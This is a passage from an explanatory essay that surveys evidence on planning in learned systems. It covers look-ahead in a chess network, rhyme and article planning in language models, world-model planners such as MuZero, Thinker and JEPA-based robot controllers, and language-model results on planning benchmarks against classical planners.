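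Across the puzzles, replacing the activations on the equivalent of h4 had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it could lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing those on even the most important unrelated square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Blocking this connection changes only one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability the network gives the correct move. A probe identified the landing square of White's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

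The plan they decoded covers three moves, counting both sides, along one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this behavior varies greatly with the position. Finding a good line doesn't guarantee that the network will play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

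Leela's network is close to a direct test of the argument about predicting skilled agents. Its developers trained this version to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run, and it learned some look-ahead. But it did not become as good as the planner it was trained to predict. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela was much weaker without search.

### Rhymes and articles in language models

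A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can plan by settling on a later word and choosing the earlier ones to fit. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen's description of the experiment, the researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, so this plan reached about six words ahead at most.

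Hanna and Ameisen split such planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They looked for both in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model must already represent "accountant" to produce "an" instead of the more common "a". Only the largest model reliably produced "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always produced "a". Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the planned word, which was two words ahead. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more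 likely in cases the model had got wrong. This worked in the middle-sized models too, so they have parts of the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

The same models planned much less on rhyming couplets than Claude had. The largest rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another, the larger models switched to the new sound in about 40 per cent of cases. But the words they then wrote before the rhyme made it no more likely than the words they had written before the change. The models seem to carry the sound forward and choose a matching word near the end of the line. The exceptions were mostly short phrases such as "in the night".

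Two other studies cover more models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyme word, and compared their accuracy at the line break with their accuracy at the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, accuracy was higher at the line break, by 0.11 at one billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. This suggests that larger models concentrate information about the rhyme there, though a probe result alone doesn't show that they use it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters. The three studies measure different things, so they don't establish how large a model has to be before it plans. In both Hanna and Ameisen's results and the Gemma-3 probe results, though, the signs of planning get stronger with size. The largest model in any of the three studies has 32 billion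 parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so leading systems may well plan further ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that choosing "an" and finding a rhyme used different circuits, and that a model could have one without the other. This counts against Wentworth's expectation that training will produce a single general-purpose search, at least in models of this size. Somebody who obtained one of these models would get limited planning for grammar and verse, but not a planner that accepts any goal.

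### Why the kind of training matters

Reinforcement learning produced the Sokoban planner, while language models start by learning to predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen point out that next-token training may put less pressure on a model to plan. During this training, the model is always given the real text so far, regardless of what it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it receives a small penalty for that word and then continues from the correct "an". A Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner has to continue from that position, and it can no longer earn the large reward for finishing the level.

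If planning comes mainly from reinforcement learning, a developer could stop after next-token training and have a predictor that does little planning. Adding a planner would then require at least another round of training. If next-token training alone produces planning in large enough models, developers lose that option as predictors improve.

Researchers have decoded plans of 50 moves in Sokoban but only a few words in language models, which fits the first possibility. However, the Sokoban network practised one puzzle that demands long plans, and most text doesn't require them. The language models were also trained to do more than predict text. Developers trained the Qwen-3 models to follow instructions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant. The experiments cover only planning inside the network, but language models can also plan by writing out their reasoning.

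### Thinker

MuZero has a separate world model and a search procedure that people designed, while DRC has neither. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger built an agent that has a separate world model but no fixed search procedure. It learns how to use the model through reinforcement learning.

Before each real move, the agent typically gets 19 imaginary ones. For each, it chooses an action to try in the model and whether to return to the current position afterwards or continue from the predicted one. It could in principle learn to try every short sequence, to imitate Monte Carlo tree search, or to ignore the model. Imaginary moves earn no reward, so they help only if they lead to better real moves. The agent must return to the current position after a set number of steps, because the model's errors may grow the further ahead it predicts.

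Every imagined sequence gets a score,

$$g=\hat r_0+\gamma \hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^n \hat r_n+\gamma^{n+1}\hat v_n,$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $\hat v_n$ is the estimated value of the last position, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The agent sees the mean and the best score for each action, and how often it has tried that action. In one Sokoban position it imagined four sequences, which pushed different boxes towards targets, and then followed the third for its next five moves.

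After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5 per cent of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the world model. The learned search accounts for only part of the improvement, because the world model also supplies a suggested policy and a value for each position, and the agent does far more computation per move.

Thinker shows that a designer doesn't have to write the search procedure, but the agent still needed a summary of its search. Chung and colleagues explain that a planner has to find candidate plans, evaluate them, compare them and carry one out, and that learning all of this at once is hard. Giving the agent every predicted position would have made it harder, so they summarised the search in usually fewer than 100 numbers, some of them borrowed from tree search.

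A separate model also makes the agent's plans easier to read. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Access to the most-visited line of MuZero's search raised accuracy for that agent from 40 to 87 per cent, and Thinker's imagined sequences helped about as much. DRC's internal activations helped only moderately. That agent had trained on 25 million moves, a tenth as many as the one Bush and colleagues studied, so its plans may not have been fully formed.

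## What happens when a planner searches an imperfect learned model

Thinker can simulate only a limited number of moves ahead because its model's errors may build up. Any planner that uses a learned model has this problem. Such planners also tend to choose plans that the model overrates.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will predict every step correctly in about 90 per cent of ten-step plans, 61 per cent of 50-step plans, and 13 per cent of 200-step plans. It would need 99.9 per cent accuracy per step to predict every step correctly in 95 per cent of 50-step plans.

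In practice, errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction can lead the model to a situation that never occurs in reality, such as a block hanging in mid-air, and its next predictions will probably be worse. Other errors have little effect. If a ball is rolling into a bowl, a small mistake about its starting position hardly changes where it ends up.

### Errors that search selects

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's score for each plan contains independent, normally distributed noise. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which on average overestimates the plan's value by 3.2 standard deviations of the noise. With only ten plans, the average overestimate would be 1.5 standard deviations. Searching more plans in this case increases the overestimate without improving the chosen plan.

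Search still helps if the plans differ in true quality. Suppose their quality and the noise in their scores have the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores 4.6 of these standard deviations above the average plan but is only 2.3 better. With ten plans, the winner scores 2.2 above average and is 1.1 better. Half of the apparent advantage is false in both cases, but searching 1,000 plans finds a better one.

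Search does damage when the model greatly overrates a few plans. If one plan in 1,000 gets a score that is far too high, a planner that samples ten plans has a 1 per cent chance of sampling an overrated one, while a planner that samples 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Either planner will choose an overrated plan whenever it finds one.

A commenter in an online discussion of whether humans will build goal-directed AI guessed that a learned model predicts well only for states and actions the agent has already experienced, so searching it for the best action would return either something familiar or nonsense. The nonsense would resemble a neural network's confident but wrong answer to an adversarial example (an input tuned to fool it).

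### MuZero's model away from its habits

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this guess. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three games, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward MuZero's learned model predicted with the total the real game gave.

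For the moves MuZero would normally make, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with every extra step. Jinke He and colleagues also ranked all possible short sequences, such as the 256 eight-step sequences in Cart Pole, by how likely MuZero was to play them. In all three games, the model's errors were larger for the sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policy that the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can add, because a planner can improve on the agent's usual moves only by finding different ones.

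They then ran the search without the trained policy's guidance, and estimated each position's value by random play inside the model instead of using the trained value function. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search using the real game.

When the policy guided the search again, searching the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching the real game did. In Breakout, it didn't beat the policy. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the guidance saves computation and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

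These results support the commenter's guess, though He and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models trained in other ways. The results also help explain why a perfect simulator added little in the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, where a trained policy and value function compensated for many of the model's errors. Someone planning with only the model would do much worse.

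### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to look only a few steps ahead. If the model predicts each step with 99 per cent accuracy, it gets all five steps of a five-step prediction right about 95 per cent of the time. But without a good value function, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can get stuck, as the short-sighted planner did in Blocksworld.

Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. They can also all make the same mistake. If all five learned from the careful Blocksworld operator, they might all predict that the hand can pull A out from under C.

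A planner can use the disagreement among models by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's average score. Suppose five models give one plan scores of 14, 9, 5, 1 and –4, and another plan 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first plan has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the penalty is one standard deviation, the first plan's score drops to –1.2 and the second's to 3.4, so the planner chooses the second. The penalty makes the planner cautious, so it will also reject good plans that are unfamiliar. No single penalty size suits every task, so someone has to choose it.

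*ICPRL* (2026) describes a check for physical puzzles that takes less compute and needs only one model. It changes an action slightly in various ways and averages the model's predicted success rates for the altered versions. An action that looks good only at one exact setting gets a low average. The check requires a prediction for every altered version, and it won't detect an error that covers a whole region of similar actions.

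Developers can also collect more data on failures. *ProWorld* (2026) uses a video model to estimate how often a robot's policy will succeed. A line fitted to its results implies that a policy with a real success rate of 10 per cent would succeed in about 26 per cent of simulations. Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data lowers that to about 19 per cent, which is still too high, and someone has to make or find the recordings.

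A planner can carry out only the first action of its plan, observe the result and plan again. Errors then have less time to accumulate, because each search starts from a real observation, but the planner has to search before every action. Replanning also can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, and it may not correct a recurring error. If the model wrongly predicts that block A can be pulled out from under block C, the planner will observe that A hasn't moved and may then try the same action again.

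### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, thinks that planning with learned models is the right basis for intelligent machines. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarises the architecture he proposed in 2022. A world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a cost module scores them, and a planner carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again. The main attraction is that a planner with a good world model needs only a new goal to take on a new task, whereas a policy trained to stack cups may need retraining to open drawers.

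LeCun also wants the model to predict a compressed representation of the future instead of an image. In a video of a robot next to a window, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf outside will move. A compressed representation can leave the leaves out. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model learns to predict the representation that an encoder network would produce from a later frame.

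He proposes handling long plans with models at several levels of detail, as *VJEPA* (2026) explains. A high-level model predicts the results of coarse steps, such as "go to the kitchen", and lower levels fill in the movements. For a plan of 1,000 movements with ten options for each, an exhaustive search would examine 10^1,000 sequences. With three levels, each dividing a step into ten smaller ones, the planner needs 111 searches of 10^10 sequences each, about 10^12 in total. This works only if the lower levels can carry out the steps chosen at the high level, and somebody has to train the high-level model.

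### Robots that plan towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one of the clearest tests of LeCun's approach on real robots. Meta's researchers first trained an encoder on a large collection of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how the encoder's representation would change when a robot arm moved. They trained this second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, which included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels.

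The user gives the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a goal in the form of a photograph. The planner looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ represents the current camera image, $s$ is the position of the arm and gripper, $P$ is the model's prediction after $T$ steps, and $z_g$ represents the photograph. The double bars add up the differences between the two representations. The search uses the *cross-entropy method*:

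1. Draw 800 candidate actions from a bell curve.
2. Predict the result of each and measure how far it is from the goal.
3. Move and narrow the bell curve to fit the best candidates.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all, and carry out the action at the centre of the final curve.

The planner repeats this before every movement. It considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data and the model predicts them less well. This limit is a crude way to keep the search away from nonsense actions.

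In one test, the best-scoring action was in the right direction but only about half the right size. Replanning can correct this kind of error, because the arm gets closer with each movement. The scores also varied smoothly across actions, which makes a good action easier to find.

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems on arms in laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. Cosmos is a model from the chip company Nvidia that generates video, and the researchers used the same search method with it. Octo is a policy that imitates demonstrations and doesn't search. These are the success rates in one of the laboratories, with ten trials per task:

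| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | – |

Both planners ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card. For each action, V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 predictions in a compressed representation, while Cosmos, a video generator, made 800. Each V-JEPA 2-AC prediction was about 150 times faster than a Cosmos prediction. The comparison favours V-JEPA 2-AC partly because it had time to evaluate ten times as many candidate actions.

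These results show that a short, standard search procedure can turn a predictor into a working robot controller without training on the tasks. But the planner looked only one step ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers did the long-range planning themselves by supplying two extra photographs, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, and telling the system how many steps to spend on each. They also tried various camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They say accumulating errors and the exponential growth of the search are obstacles to longer plans.

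### Larger models with the same planner

A stronger world model can do without some of this help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on nearly 6,700 hours of robot activity. On the real robot, the planner received a photograph of the final result but no intermediate ones, and it used the same settings for every model and task. The largest model succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts at grasping, 50 per cent at lifting and 27 per cent at picking up and placing an object. Planning several steps ahead with this model took several seconds on multiple graphics processors.

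Since the planner stayed the same, the improvement with size came from the model. With models below 2 billion parameters, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped the object. In simulation, reaching a position required about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, getting round an obstacle required 10 to 100 times as many, and pushing an object towards a target required about 10^22. This is good evidence that planning can be a small addition to a strong model when the task takes only a few seconds.

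However, the obstacle task also shows that planning depends heavily on how the model is trained, since a model can be accurate one step ahead and still be poor for planning. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on predictions two steps ahead. Larger models then did only slightly better on the task than smaller ones, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the last phase of training used predictions ten steps ahead and sharper images, performance improved steadily with computation.

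Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions and doesn't search. It placed objects successfully 53 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the planner, but it never succeeded at lifting and rarely at grasping. The policy and the planner had different kinds of goals and different training, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, the planner did worst on the task that needs the longest plan.

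### Subgoals and misleading distances

A planner that does well on short tasks can fail on longer ones. In PushT, a standard test, the system must push a T-shaped block into a target position. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, started with a planner that combined a small JEPA model with the cross-entropy method. It succeeded 94.5 per cent of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 3.5 per cent at 75 steps. It never succeeded from random starting positions.

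They then trained a second network on successful demonstrations. Every 25 steps, this network predicts a subgoal, which is what the representation should be 25 steps later, and the original planner searches for actions that reach it. The success rate rose to 91.8 per cent at 75 steps and to 82.4 per cent from random starts. Predicting the subgoal took a quarter of a second, compared with nearly a second for the search. With 200 good demonstrations instead of more than 8,000, the system succeeded 76 per cent of the time from random starts.

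This repair took little data or computation, but it gave up some of the generality that LeCun wants. The second network learned one task from examples of people or programs doing it well, so a new task would need new demonstrations. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also cite an earlier system, built on a different model, that used a second layer of search to choose subgoals and raised success at 75 steps from 17 to 61 per cent.

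The score can be wrong even if the predictions are right. The encoder may produce similar representations for two images of the block even though the block has to turn halfway round to get from one to the other. Distance in the compressed representation is then a poor guide to how far the block still has to move. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) reports that reshaping the representation improved planning in several manipulation and navigation tasks. An encoder may also leave out something the planner needs, which *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls "physical representation laziness".

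Changes of this kind can make a large difference. In robot-arm tests reported in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a planner using V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time. Replacing the part that makes predictions raised this to 58.3 per cent. The full Slot-JEPA system, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1 per cent.

### Good pictures and good control

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video generators, which can now produce very realistic scenes, also make good world models. The researchers connected various generators to the same planning loop. A policy proposes a few plans, the generator makes a video of what each would lead to, and a scoring procedure picks one. In the tests below, the policy was a model that understands both images and text. "Trained on actions" means the researchers further trained the generator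 on recordings of actions and their results.

| World model | Identify a hidden object | Find the place in a photograph | Use a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, trained on actions | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, trained on actions | 62.6% | 45.1% | – |

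Zhang and colleagues found that image quality predicted success less well than whether the video followed the proposed action. A small generator trained on actions did better than one nine times its size that was not trained on actions. One exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes only text instructions, which had the highest score on the object task, at 64.8 per cent.

The robot arm gained at most two percentage points, or four extra successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think that contact between objects is much harder to predict than the view from a new position. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly reports that commercial video models score highest on appearance but have only a limited advantage on measures that matter to robots. This is compatible with the finding by Zholus and colleagues that lower prediction error went with better planning, because they measured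 how well a model predicted the results of particular actions, not how real its images looked.

In the object task, raising the average number of simulations per attempt from three to eleven increased SVD's success rate from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. A search over so few candidates is unlikely to find a plan that the model scores far too highly, so this result doesn't show that searching thousands of plans would also be safe.

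The policy that proposes the plans also made a large difference. In the navigation task, a simple rule of thumb succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time on its own and 22.9 per cent of the time with the trained Wan2.1. The image-and-text model without a world model succeeded more often than the rule of thumb did with Wan2.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a planner needs a reasonably good source of proposals as well as a good simulator.

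### Large action spaces

An action for a robot arm with a gripper takes only seven numbers, while a human body has dozens of joint angles. A planner that tried ten settings for each number would have ten million combinations to test with seven numbers and 10^40 with 40. The cross-entropy method tests only a sample of the combinations, but it still needs far more samples as the number of dimensions grows.

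Wang, Darrell and colleagues call planning in such spaces "a difficult and unsolved problem" in *Lifting Ego World Models for Planning and Control*. They don't oppose LeCun's programme, and one of them, Amir Bar, has written papers on world models with him.

One remedy is to search over *waypoints* instead of joint angles. Four points marked on the camera image show where the pelvis, head and two hands should go next, so the planner chooses eight numbers. A trained policy then works out the joint movements. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026), a longer account of the work, explains that this avoids the exponential growth of the search. The method reduced the error in the final joint positions by a factor of up to 4.7, and it also worked in places the system had never encountered. But the policy has to learn from recordings of bodies in motion, so a user with only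 the original world model would need to obtain those recordings and train the policy before the search became manageable.

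## How well language models plan on benchmarks

The robots in the last section had to plan with learned models that were partly wrong. Planning benchmarks for language models mostly avoid this problem because the prompt contains the complete rules. It lists what each action requires and changes, where everything is at the start, and what the goal is. The language model then writes a plan. Since it is given a perfect world model, its score should depend mainly on how well it plans.

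### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,000 prompts made from planning competition problems. A typical prompt gives the Blocksworld rules in plain English, a solved example, and a new problem to solve. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and a plan validator carries out the actions one at a time. The plan passes if every action is legal and the final state meets the goal.

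The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. PlanBench uses problems like these for eight kinds of task. Two OpenAI models, InstructGPT-3 and the later GPT-4, scored as follows:

| Task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Find a cheapest plan | 5.8% | 33.0% |
| Decide whether a plan works and, if not, why | 12.0% | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a list of actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |
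| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |
| Extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 9.8% | 28.2% |
| Reuse the beginning of an example plan | 17.0% | 65.3% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goal conditions reordered | 77.8% | 76.8% |

GPT-4 found a valid plan for only about a third of the problems, but it was no better at prediction. Given a state and a list of legal actions, it worked out the resulting state 31.8 per cent of the time. It often failed to apply the rules even though the prompt stated them exactly. Its planning failures are therefore weak evidence about how hard planning is for a system that already predicts well.

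PlanBench also has obfuscated versions, which replace every name with a misleading word or a random string. With random strings, the stacking action shown earlier might look like this:

```
(:action q7f
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (zk2 ?x) (m9p ?y))
  :effect (and (t4w ?x ?y) (m9p ?x) (h1c)
               (not (zk2 ?x)) (not (m9p ?y))))
```

The rules haven't changed, so a classical planner does exactly as well as before. The best-known obfuscated version is Mystery Blocksworld.

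### Retrieval or planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose research group built PlanBench, thinks that language models of the GPT-4 era answered planning questions without planning. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that they are good at "universal approximate retrieval", which means reconstructing likely text word by word from their training data. On this view, a language model trained on much of the web is like a job candidate who has studied enough old interview questions to answer many of them, but may not be able to work out a new one.

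An earlier paper from the group, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), similarly attributes the power of language models to finding patterns, not to simulating a world model from first principles. The paper predicts that they will suggest plausible plans in many domains, but with no guarantee that the plans work. On this view, they should propose plans for other software to check, as *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) recommends.

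Obfuscation tests the idea because it makes remembered text about blocks much less useful but leaves the problem the same. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports scores for ten language models without special training in reasoning. LLaMA 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 62.6 per cent of the problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, the obfuscated version, no model reached 5 per cent, and most solved nothing without an example. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the problems back into ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine translating the problems with solving them should have recovered most of its score, but GPT-4 got only 10 per cent.

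This is good evidence that those models relied heavily on familiar wording. It doesn't quite prove retrieval, because someone who is reasoning also finds meaningless names harder to keep apart.

Models of that generation could also do much better when prompted to check their own plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan and then go through it action by action, checking each action's conditions and writing down the resulting state. If it found a mistake, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. This raised its score on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent, with no outside checker and no further training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68 to 89.5 per cent, but Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. So the larger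 models could apply the rules fairly reliably when prompted to do so one step at a time. On harder delivery problems, with up to four cities and eight packages, Gemini's score rose only from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent.

### o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*. This is a language model that its developer has trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week, and Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added further problems:

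| Problems | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | – | 94.0% |
| Logistics, with random strings | – | 52.0% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | – | 23.6% |
| Sokoban, 1 to 4 boxes | 0% | 12.7% |

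o1-preview solved nearly all the small problems with ordinary names. Its score fell by about half or more when the names changed, although it still did far better than any earlier model. It also did much worse on larger problems, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps. Most of the larger problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

A competent planner should also detect when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. With random strings, it correctly labelled only 16 impossible, and it wrongly labelled 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems impossible.

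Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost $42.12, against $1.80 for GPT-4. It averaged 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all of those problems on a personal computer in an average of 0.12 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 was a real advance but neither robust nor obviously worth its price. They had described earlier models as retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and guessed that OpenAI had trained it somewhat like AlphaGo, with pieces of written reasoning in place of moves.

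### 360 new tasks

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, which includes a model from 2026, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the language models had already seen the answers. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's main Blocksworld set.

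Each language model received the full rules in PDDL, the task, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. A validator checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

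Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In this table, the second number for each language model is its score after obfuscation with random strings, which makes no difference to the classical planners:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
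|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies) | 18 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern on a floor) | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (take passengers to their floors in a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (explore a planet and send back data) | 34 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
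| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate) | 15 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages by road) | 33 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in four domains and lost to the best of them in the other four, by a wide margin in Rovers. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini did.

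Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when the plan repeats a pattern, as it does in Childsnack and Spanner. Spanner is also awkward for a planner that relies on the delete relaxation, because each spanner works only once and the agent can't walk back for another. In the relaxed problem a spanner never wears out, so one appears to be enough for every nut. A reader of the rules can see at once that the agent should pick up every spanner on the way. This resembles Wentworth's idea of starting from the tightest constraint.

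Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5 in the lift domain. An error in any step would have made the whole plan fail. The test set includes tasks with up to 477 blocks, but they don't claim that a language model solved one that large.

### Familiar domains in disguise

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks when their wording was obfuscated, which lowered its score by 5.7 per cent. Scores fell by 26 per cent for GPT-5, 41 per cent for the open model DeepSeek-R1 and 100 per cent for GPT-4.1. Retrieval of familiar wording therefore explains much of the weaker models' performance, but little of the strongest model's.

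However, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain. For instance, it recognised Sokoban from a grid with things that move when pushed. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never identified the other four. Once it had recognised a domain, it could draw on whatever it had learned about that domain in training.

This recall can't be the main reason for the obfuscated score. If it were, Gemini should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven in those (from 141 to 134) and a net seven in the domains it did recognise (from 104 to 97). These numbers are small, and Corrêa and colleagues accept that recall may have helped in the recognised domains.

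Gemini's reasoning shows that in Blocksworld it often uses the take-apart-and-rebuild policy, which needs no search. A high Blocksworld score therefore shows that the language model can choose a suitable policy and carry it out over a long plan without losing track of the state. That is useful planning, but the policy was already well known, so the four domains that Gemini did not recognise are better evidence that it can find a method from the rules.

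### What the comparison leaves out

According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners, even where they solve as many tasks. Each planner ran on one processor core and usually solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one task, and it wrote substantially more for obfuscated tasks than for ordinary ones.

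Any valid plan counted as a success, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest possible plan. For most purposes a plan doesn't need to be the shortest, so this restriction matters less than the next one.

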